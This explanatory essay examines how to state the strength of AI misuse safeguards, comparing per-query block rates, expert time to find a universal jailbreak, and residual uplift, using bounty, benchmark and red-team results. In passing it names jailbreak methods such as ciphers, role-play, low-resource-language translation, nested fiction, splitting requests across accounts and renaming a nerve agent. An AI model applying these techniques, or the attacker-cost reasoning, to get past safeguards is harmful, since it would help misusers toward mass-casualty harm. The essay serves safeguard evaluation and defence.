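# How to state the strength of an AI misuse safeguard: block rate, time to a universal jailbreak, or residual uplift

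## Misuse safeguards and the risk claim they support

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops or deters users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters on what users type and what the models answer, ban accounts, and sometimes check who a customer is. They worry mainly about large harms, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, where a capable model might help people do more than they could without it. A developer usually then argues that, with the safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. To support that argument, the developer has to state how well the safeguards work, and the right kind of figure depends on its role in the argument.

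### The layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company with several layers of safeguards. If a user wants help making a pathogen, they first need an account. The developer asks for proof of identity (banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC), so that someone who loses one account cannot easily open another. An input classifier, which is a separate AI model, then screens the request for danger, and rejects and logs whatever it flags. A request that gets through reaches the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can still withhold the answer. A user who keeps trying faces slower measures: a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the matter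 to the authorities.

Two further measures are meant to keep the others working. The imaginary developer pays for reports of successful attacks, and every 24 hours it updates the assistant and the classifiers in response to the attacks it has learned of. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, names the three groups of safeguards in its guide *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Access safeguards keep attackers out of the system, system safeguards prevent those with access from eliciting harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time.

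The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists known weaknesses in every layer of safeguards. Refusal training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the capability intact, so an adversarial prompt can still draw it out. An attacker can get round a filter by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps, or by spreading the steps over several accounts. Filters also block legitimate scientists. Monitoring for abuse over weeks requires telling suspicious patterns from ordinary research without violating users' privacy, which is hard. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, by filtering the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards, and if this works, the other layers have less to protect. But vaccine makers use the same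 virology as attackers, and the Forum warns that fairly modest effort may reverse unlearning.

Stacking imperfect layers helps because an attacker has to beat all of them. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguise fools both, the second filter adds nothing and the rate stays at one in ten. The Forum therefore asks for layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". Evaluators can't calculate the strength of the whole stack simply by multiplying the layers' individual scores. Most tests also don't cover the whole stack. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, they largely concern model-level safeguards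 and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release.

### Jailbreaks, uplift and the end of the inability argument

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and it worries developers more because an attacker who finds it once can keep reusing it. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into a prompt that yields the response unrestricted access would have given. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines it more loosely, as a jailbreak that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". In practice, each study sets its own threshold for "most". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's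 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were still drafting a common definition in the summer of 2026.

To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers hire or reward people, called a red team, to defeat the safeguards and report how they did it. A bounty opens this work to outsiders and pays them if they succeed. The Frontier Model Forum explains that red-teaming differs from running a benchmark because it tests existing safeguards under attack, usually with human experts who adjust to what the model does.

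If a model could not help much with large-scale harm even without safeguards, the risk argument does not need evidence of how strong the safeguards are. The developer can test the model with the safeguards off and show that it gives a would-be attacker little help. This is an inability argument, and it explains why SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risk, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. SecureBio wants to know what the model could do if somebody got round them.

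Such tests measure uplift, the amount by which access to the AI system raises a misuser's chance of causing harm, or the expected harm, above what other available tools allow. Uplift therefore depends on what those other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when (by assumption) no other tool could, would have given an attacker a new capability. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a model with the same output today gives no uplift.

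Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can no longer use the inability argument once the model without safeguards (the pre-mitigation model) provides meaningful uplift. The developer has to argue instead about the same model with its safeguards on (the post-mitigation model). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in roughly this position on biology. Each company grants that its most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities and points to its safeguards in response. The essay says their published evidence ranges from almost nothing to reasonable outlines from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it still does not accept as full safety cases.

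A claim about a model's risk can depend entirely on its safeguards, as two of Anthropic's models show. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Anthropic claims that it provides no such unique offensive capability. Because the underlying model is the same, that claim rests on the safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls, having learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available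 again on 1 July.

### The claim at the top, and who establishes which part

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases have a history in safety-critical engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) notes their growing prominence in the safety policies of leading AI developers but criticises how the AI field has approached them so far. The top-level claim in Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case is essentially that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the AI assistant stays below a threshold T.

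T might be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. The developer sets T by translating a verbal risk level from its own policy into a number. The word "expected" means that a rare catastrophe counts in proportion to its probability. As a hypothetical example, if ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000, and the assistant raises each one's chance of success by one in a thousand, it adds 100 expected deaths a year, and the claim is true only if T is above 100. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that exists without the assistant, so attacks that would have succeeded anyway do not count. The claim also has to specify the attacker. Theirs concerns the novice, an individual with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Safeguards that stop a novice may do little against a well-funded laboratory.

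No single team knows enough to establish all this. Threat specialists can estimate how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist and how much damage a success does. Together with capability testers, they can also estimate how much the unguarded model would add to attackers' chances of success. The red team tests how hard the safeguards are to get past. Clymer and colleagues collect these inputs separately and combine them only at the end, in a quantitative uplift model. The safeguard team can then state what the safeguards achieve against a given attacker, and somebody else can take that statement as given and work out the harm, which is the downstream risk argument. The split also lets each team revise its part when a new jailbreak or threat estimate comes in.

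The two parts can come from different organisations. A company that builds a product on another firm's model has to argue that the model is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that these companies would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model as a component, and that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

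The AI Security Institute recommends that a developer arrive at its statement in five steps. First, the developer states the requirement that the safeguards must meet, ideally with the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it documents evidence that they are sufficient, which can include red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks, and it brings in third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because safeguards that were robust at release can weaken as new jailbreaks appear. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it.

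These steps are sensible, but a developer could follow all five and still be unsure what to measure. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which metrics should express how effective safeguards are and which thresholds on those metrics would correspond to a given level of risk.

### Three candidate figures and five tests

Three candidates are in use, and the dispute over Fable 5 brought out a version of each.

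The block rate is the share of harmful queries in a stated test set that the safeguards stop (the share that gets through is the attack success rate). After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is measured in hours of expert work or in money. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours in total on red-teaming before launch and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

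Residual uplift is the added ability that a misuser still gets from a model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic made an argument about uplift when it replied that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report.

A figure must pass five tests to support a claim about T, and each test follows from the structure of the argument above.

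1. It enters the calculation of harm. Someone downstream must be able to put the figure into the sum that ends in expected deaths or dollars. When Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, it ranked products, and no arithmetic turns a rank into a number of deaths.

2. It holds against an attacker who adapts. A user whose question a classifier stops can rephrase it, split it up or search the internet for a trick that works, and the figure has to describe how that user fares in the end.

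3. Evidence can bound it. The argument can do without the exact value, provided that the value it uses errs on the side of caution. An engineer can certify that a bridge carries forty tonnes without knowing the load at which it would collapse. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, so that the measured difficulty understates the difficulty for a real novice.

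4. The safeguard team can vouch for it without knowing everything about the model and the world. A red-teamer can testify to how she got an answer past the classifiers, but hardly to how many people would like to start an epidemic.

5. It comes with a stated period for which it holds. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers within about three weeks of releasing the model, so a figure from launch day described a system that users no longer had in July. Clymer and colleagues build the period into their claim: their developer undertakes to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, and must therefore bound the risk one month ahead.

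It is not obvious that any figure can pass all five tests. The figure has to be usable in calculating harm, and the safeguard team has to be able to vouch for it, but these two requirements are hard to meet together. The closer a figure is to actual harm, the more its author has to know about attackers, pathogens and power grids, and the safety case divides the work so that the safeguard team doesn't need that knowledge.

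## Per-query block rate

If a tester sends 1,000 harmful queries to a guarded system and gets 10 harmful answers, the block rate is 99%. Research papers more often report this as an attack success rate of 1%. Either figure needs to be reported with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the same safeguards block, because a system could achieve a perfect block rate by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

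Anthropic has had to trade its block rate against refusals of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers that the company trained on examples a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype held up well in a bounty programme, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a product. For the next version, the team listed much more harmless content and reset the classifiers' thresholds to block as many jailbreaks as possible within ceilings it had already fixed for the false-positive rate. In a test of 5,681 attempts to get chemical-weapons information, using jailbreak techniques left out of the training data, the guarded model blocked over 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals in a random sample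 of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to answer rose by 23.7%. The successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), reduced the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

The 0.38-point rise is an average over all users. Sharma and colleagues note that it was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so it affects a chemistry student more than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

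### The test set, the attack and the judge

Every block rate depends on which queries the tester sends. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its ordinary refusal training and no classifiers, on two collections of jailbreak attempts. On the first, 86% succeeded, and on the second, about 14%. The team built the first collection by combining known tricks and keeping only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. The second was a random sample of what human red-teamers had sent to a prototype guarded by classifiers. Even the model without refusal training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to slip past the classifiers. The two tests also differed in the version of the model and in how much detail counted as success. A report could therefore state that refusal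 training stops 14% of attacks or about 86% on practically the same model, depending on the collection used.

Testers also affect the result through their choice of underlying requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The testers kept a request as a candidate only if at least two of twelve trial systems had answered it unsafely, and they preferred candidates that most of the systems had handled safely. A jailbreak test needs requests that systems normally refuse, but selecting them this way means that the resulting rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

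In the same benchmark, eight open-weight systems (models whose weights anyone can download) gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests, and to 18.65% after the researchers wrapped the requests in eleven known jailbreaks. The share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. These two hazards had the highest block rates on plain requests and the largest drops under attack. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised prompts.

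A measured block rate also depends on how answers are judged harmful, which is usually done by another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored them with three different judges. One of the attacks translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put this attack's success rate at 96.0%. A language-model judge, which also rated how specific and convincing the answers were, put it at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Which judge was strictest depended on the attack. The third judge, a trained classifier, fell between the other two on the translation attack but recorded no successes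 for an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, where the language-model judge recorded 37.3%.

Current judges are better, but they still make errors large enough to matter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, compared its automated judge with 600 human labels. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbroken, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. A block rate from this judge would overstate how well the safeguards work.

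The MLCommons judge errs mostly in the other direction. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers in its calibration set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would have reported an unsafe share of at least 37.9%, but the reported share under attack is 18.65%. Presumably the calibration answers were harder to judge than most. The known error rates can't be used to correct the 18.65% into a true rate, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise.

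### Repeated tries

A block rate describes one try, and an attacker can try again. If each try gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

At a block rate of 99%, each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, so an attacker who makes 100 tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. At a block rate of 99.9%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries for the same chance. That is a real improvement, but a patient person or a short script can make 1,000 tries if nothing else stops them.

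Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a small open-weight model. They sent 50 harmful requests once each, without any jailbreak, and all three judges found that the model answered none of them. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording and a standard randomness setting. The language-model judge counted 50% of the requests as answered at least once, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The keyword judge gave 100%, partly because it counted gibberish as an answer. If every request were equally likely to be answered, a chance of about 0.7% per try would be enough to produce the 50% figure. A tester who sent each of the 50 requests once would then see a perfect block rate about 70% of the time.

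The formula can also overstate how much repetition helps an attacker, because requests don't all have the same chance of being answered. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models and counted a request as answered if any try within a fixed budget succeeded. For Vicuna, an early open-weight model, the share answered rose from 58% with 5 tries to 98% with 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose only from 5% to 9%. If every request had had the same small chance of being answered, 80 tries would have raised the 5% to about 56%. Apparently, Claude Sonnet 4 would eventually answer a few of the requests but refused the great majority however often they were repeated. An attacker therefore gains little by repeating a request to that model and has to try a different approach.

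### Two safeguards that both block 99%

Suppose an attacker needs 50 harmful answers, because his project has many steps, and consider two safeguards that each block 99% of queries.

With safeguard A, each query has an independent 1% chance of getting through, whatever strategy the attacker uses. One answer takes 100 queries on average, so 50 answers take about 5,000.

With safeguard B, 99% of strategies never work and 1% always work. The attacker tries strategies at random and needs 100 queries on average to find one that works. The last of these queries gives him his first answer, and the same strategy gives him the other 49 at one query each, for a total of about 149 queries.

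In general, r answers take r/p queries against A and 1/p + r − 1 against B. The first answer takes the same number of queries against both, and the gap widens with each further answer. A tester who picks a new strategy for each query will measure a 99% block rate for both safeguards. A larger test won't reveal the difference, since it only makes her more certain of the 99%.

The strategy that always works against B is a universal jailbreak, which the block rate can't detect. Testers can look for one separately. Sharma and colleagues checked whether any single disguise in their automated test had extracted answers to all ten target questions, and none had. This is useful evidence that the failures were not all of type B, but the 95% figure doesn't reflect it.

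The block rate becomes more useful in a risk argument once something limits the number of tries, because it can then be used to estimate what an attack would cost. If the developer bans an account after five blocked tries, an attacker facing safeguard A has a 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, chance of getting an answer from each account before the ban. The attacker then uses up about 20 accounts per answer, or about 1,000 accounts for all 50 answers. If identity checks raise the price of a fresh account to, say, $50, the project costs about $50,000, which is more than the $30,000 available to the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

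It does so only for safeguard A. The attacker loses about 20 accounts to B while he looks for a strategy that works, which at $50 an account costs him about $1,000. After that, nothing he sends is blocked, so he loses no more accounts. A developer who wants to rely on bans must therefore show that the safeguard's failures are spread out as well as rare, which a block rate can't show.

Bans also make the false-positive rate more important. If classifiers wrongly stop 0.38% of a user's harmless conversations, the user collects five blocks in about 1,300 conversations on average, and a working chemist would reach five sooner. The developer can let old blocks expire, which gives attackers more tries, or have a person review each ban, which costs money.

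### Plain requests and jailbreaks in current models

Tests by Timm and colleagues suggest that the difference between A and B matters in practice, because models that refuse plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The team wrote 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and the rest are less technical and openly malicious. The team sent each request ten times to four leading models without any jailbreak, and counted it as answered if any of the ten answers satisfied the judge. They then tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks to find universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

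Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 plain requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and xAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore had the same block rate, 99.7%. The random search then found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 more combinations, which raised the count to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and left it at zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

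In chemistry the contrast is sharper, because no model answered a single plain request:

| Model | Plain chemistry requests answered | Blocked at the API: technical requests | Blocked at the API: openly malicious requests | Universal chemistry jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 72 | 100% | 100% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 72 | 2.8% | 0% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 72 | 2.8% | 0% | Yes |
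| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 72 | 38.9% | 38.9% | Yes |

Grok 4.5 answered 0 of 36 plain requests in each half of the chemistry set, but Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools would find a universal jailbreak there for about $102. In biology, it answered one request, and the random search found no universal jailbreak. A difference of one request in 72 is small, but a reader who judged by plain requests alone would have wrongly worried more about biology than chemistry.

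The API columns count only requests blocked at the API, the interface through which outside programs reach a model, before the model begins to write. They leave out requests that the model receives and declines in its own words, which the block rate includes. Mistaking the API figure for the block rate would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol stops 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests, when it answered none of them. The API figures are also a poor guide to robustness in this domain, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same API figures but opposite results.

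The biology results offer some evidence on the other side. The APIs blocked at least 80% of biology requests for every model, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Filters in front of the models may well have helped, but four models are too few to settle this, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same attacks in chemistry even though its API blocked hardly any plain requests there.

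### Proposed replacements

Several researchers argue that a single success rate leaves out too much and suggest alternatives. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) note that most jailbreaks have settings, such as the number of worked examples or the choice of template, and that papers tend to report the setting that worked best. They propose two additional figures. The first is (best − mean) / best, where best and mean are the highest and average success rates across settings. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one does well. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests for which at least one tested setting succeeds.

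Their most striking case is an attack that teaches the model a secret code through examples and then makes the harmful request in that code. They ran it in 36 settings on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The best setting succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average setting on about 16%, which gives a score of 0.80. Every request succeeded in at least one setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, but 43% succeeded in at least one setting. A defender who knew only the 17% figure would have underestimated by more than half the share of requests that would succeed for an attacker with time to try every setting.

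Comparing the best strategy's success rate with the mean distinguishes the two safeguards above. Every strategy succeeds against A about 1% of the time, so the best and mean rates are nearly equal, given enough queries per strategy. Against B, the best strategy always succeeds and the mean is 1%, which gives a score of 0.99. However, this comparison only helps if the tester has tried a strategy that works. If only 1% of strategies work against B, a tester who samples 50 has about a 60% chance of missing every one that works and reporting that B blocks every attack.

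Maple and colleagues agree that researchers should keep reporting the best setting. Some object that this is the right result to report because it represents what an attacker can do, but they reply that it understates an attacker who switches settings whenever one fails. This seems right. To address the complaint about cost, they ask researchers only to report more fully on settings they have already run. That works for academic papers on small models, but Maple and colleagues did not run the test themselves on the most capable commercial models because of the expense.

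The other main proposal is to plot success against effort. Luo and Han show that papers use the term attack success rate loosely. Some average over all tries, some count a request as broken if any of N tries succeeds, and some count it if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. They combine the last two under a fixed budget of queries, so an attack with many variants gets fewer tries with each. Nguyen and colleagues show why a fixed budget matters. In their main test, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that uses nested fiction by 64% to 32%, but the first was allowed up to 25 answers and the other only one. When they limited both to five, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. This change also left it with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend plotting a curve of success against the number of repeated requests.

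Such a curve accounts for repeated attempts, but it can still miss concentrated failure. If the tester treats every request separately and draws fresh strategies for each, safeguards A and B produce the same curve, 1 − 0.99^K. Their results differ only if the tester reuses a strategy that worked on one request for the next, as a real attacker would, and counts total answers against total queries.

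### Why testers keep the rate

Maple, Yucel and colleagues cite some of these criticisms but keep the attack success rate in the MLCommons benchmark because it is widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work. They report it alongside the rate on plain requests, and they grade systems relative to a fixed reference system so that some of the judge's errors cancel. The average gap between plain and jailbroken requests fell from 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57 in this one, but they caution that this is not direct evidence of safer models, since the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

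The search for universal jailbreaks also depends on success rates. When Timm and colleagues call a technique universal because it works on 75% of requests, they are using an attack success rate for a single strategy. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier is also a rate for a single known technique. It is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't show how many other techniques would get through.

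A block rate is most informative when it is low or when it changes. If a model answers harmful requests when asked directly, people can misuse it without a jailbreak, and a simple test can show this. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such a test, with 542 prompts that PhD-level specialists wrote by hand. A general-purpose model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including some close to the boundary. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. The more cautious models did somewhat worse on the harmless prompts, mostly on those right at the boundary.

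SecureBio has not yet tested jailbreaks with these prompts, so a high score doesn't establish that a model resists them. The scores can still be used to track changes. During the three months in which the team finished the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google introduced blocks at the API, and the model answered as many harmless prompts as before. Meanwhile, the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 on the dangerous prompts fell, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A developer that runs a fixed set of prompts after every update can detect such a drop within a day, long before a new round of expert red-teaming could.

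## Time to a universal jailbreak in bounties and expert testing

Against a safeguard like B above, which blocks 99% of queries but has a few strategies that always work, an attacker spends F hours finding one of them and then c hours on each answer, so r answers take

F + c × r

hours. If the search takes seven hours and each answer one minute, 50 answers take less than eight hours. When a harm requires many answers, F therefore matters much more than the block rate.

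Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a complex process raises many separate questions, and a novice needs detailed help with nearly all of them. A single answer doesn't help him much. The answers must also be reliable, because he can't check scientific claims himself.

However, an attacker can also combine several narrow jailbreaks. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked its testers for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. His objection is fair, because the time to find a universal jailbreak overstates the protection if another route takes less effort. A cautious tester would also record how long it takes to get all the answers by any combination of techniques.

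### What testers count as universal

Testers disagree on how many requests a technique must work on, and how good the answers must be, for it to count as a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and draw answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that gets the model to answer five set questions, each from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. The table compares these definitions with those in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic's work on classifiers, and the FAR.AI leaderboard by Timm and colleagues.

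| Who | Requests the technique must work on | Required quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | No share stated | Same as with unrestricted access |
| Sharma and colleagues, general definition | The vast majority in a domain | Highly detailed and specific |
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty rules | All ten target questions | At least half the score of an unrestricted model |
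| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% in a domain | Enough to satisfy an automated judge |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 bounty | All five target questions | A successful answer |
| UK AI Security Institute | A range of malicious requests | Accuracy close to that of an unguarded model |

A strict definition of a universal jailbreak makes a safeguard look stronger, because testers need longer to find something that qualifies. Under the definition by Clymer and colleagues, a technique that slightly degrades every answer wouldn't count, although a novice might still learn a great deal from those answers. Requiring a single fixed prompt also excludes methods that rewrite each question automatically, which a real attacker would use. A loose definition is more cautious, but it may count techniques that draw only shallow or wrong answers. Hours measured under different definitions are therefore not comparable.

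### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype classifiers in a bounty programme run through HackerOne. From 800 applicants they invited 405, including academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over about two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions it answered.

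To grade the answers, the team put each question to a version of the model without refusal training and listed the key points in its responses. A language model then checked how many of these points a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

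Nobody recorded the hours participants worked, so the team estimated them from usage logs, calibrated against participants' survey responses. The estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours matches the lower end of that interval.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail the unrestricted model gives, and nine answered more than six. When the team required the same detail as the unrestricted model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports combined. The combined figure partly addresses Willison's objection, because it allows a participant to use a different trick for each question.

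Whether the nine best reports include a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. A single technique that answered eight of the ten questions with half the detail would pass a 75% threshold, so under a rule like FAR.AI's, the same bounty might have produced one universal jailbreak or even several. However, Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored higher than they deserved, because participants exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the classifiers. Participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out answers so long that they hit the listed points through volume.

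One other report at first appeared to answer everything. The team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count this report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable for judging the classifier or the repaired system. But an attacker doesn't care which component fails, so for the whole system that participants tested, the count should arguably be one rather than zero.

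### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break another classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours across more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

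Anthropic accepted one of the four jailbreaks, by a team of two, as universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the jailbreak substantially for some others. The other two didn't meet the contest's criteria, although both had obtained detailed answers to every question. Any of the four would have been enough for an attacker who wanted answers only to the contest's eight questions. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, and replacing the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word such as "water". Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

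Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

### Later bounties

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, and no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

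OpenAI invited outside researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT agent into answering ten biological and chemical questions. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten answered and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these terms for testing that began on 16 September 2025. The smaller prize is useful for a risk argument because it rewards an easier attack that a search for one universal prompt would miss. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5 dropped the smaller prize, leaving only discretionary awards for partial success. They also limited the test to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

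In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement does not say how many hours participants spent searching, and it does not name a winner. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because skilled people had searched hard and failed or because too few had tried. A bounty supports a claim about effort only if the developer publishes how long people searched and what they found.

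### Expert times at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's red team measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute says the team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Davies, who leads the team, gives further times from this work in *State of Jailbreaks*. The table's remaining two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

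| System | Requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a public attack |
| A leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, using a new attack |
| One system, well-defended category | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same system, other categories | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
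| Recent systems from different providers | Biological misuse | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is about 40-fold, but each time comes from a single test. If each search had a constant chance of success per hour, these two times would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. The attacks themselves are firmer evidence of progress, because the experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent one for the later system.

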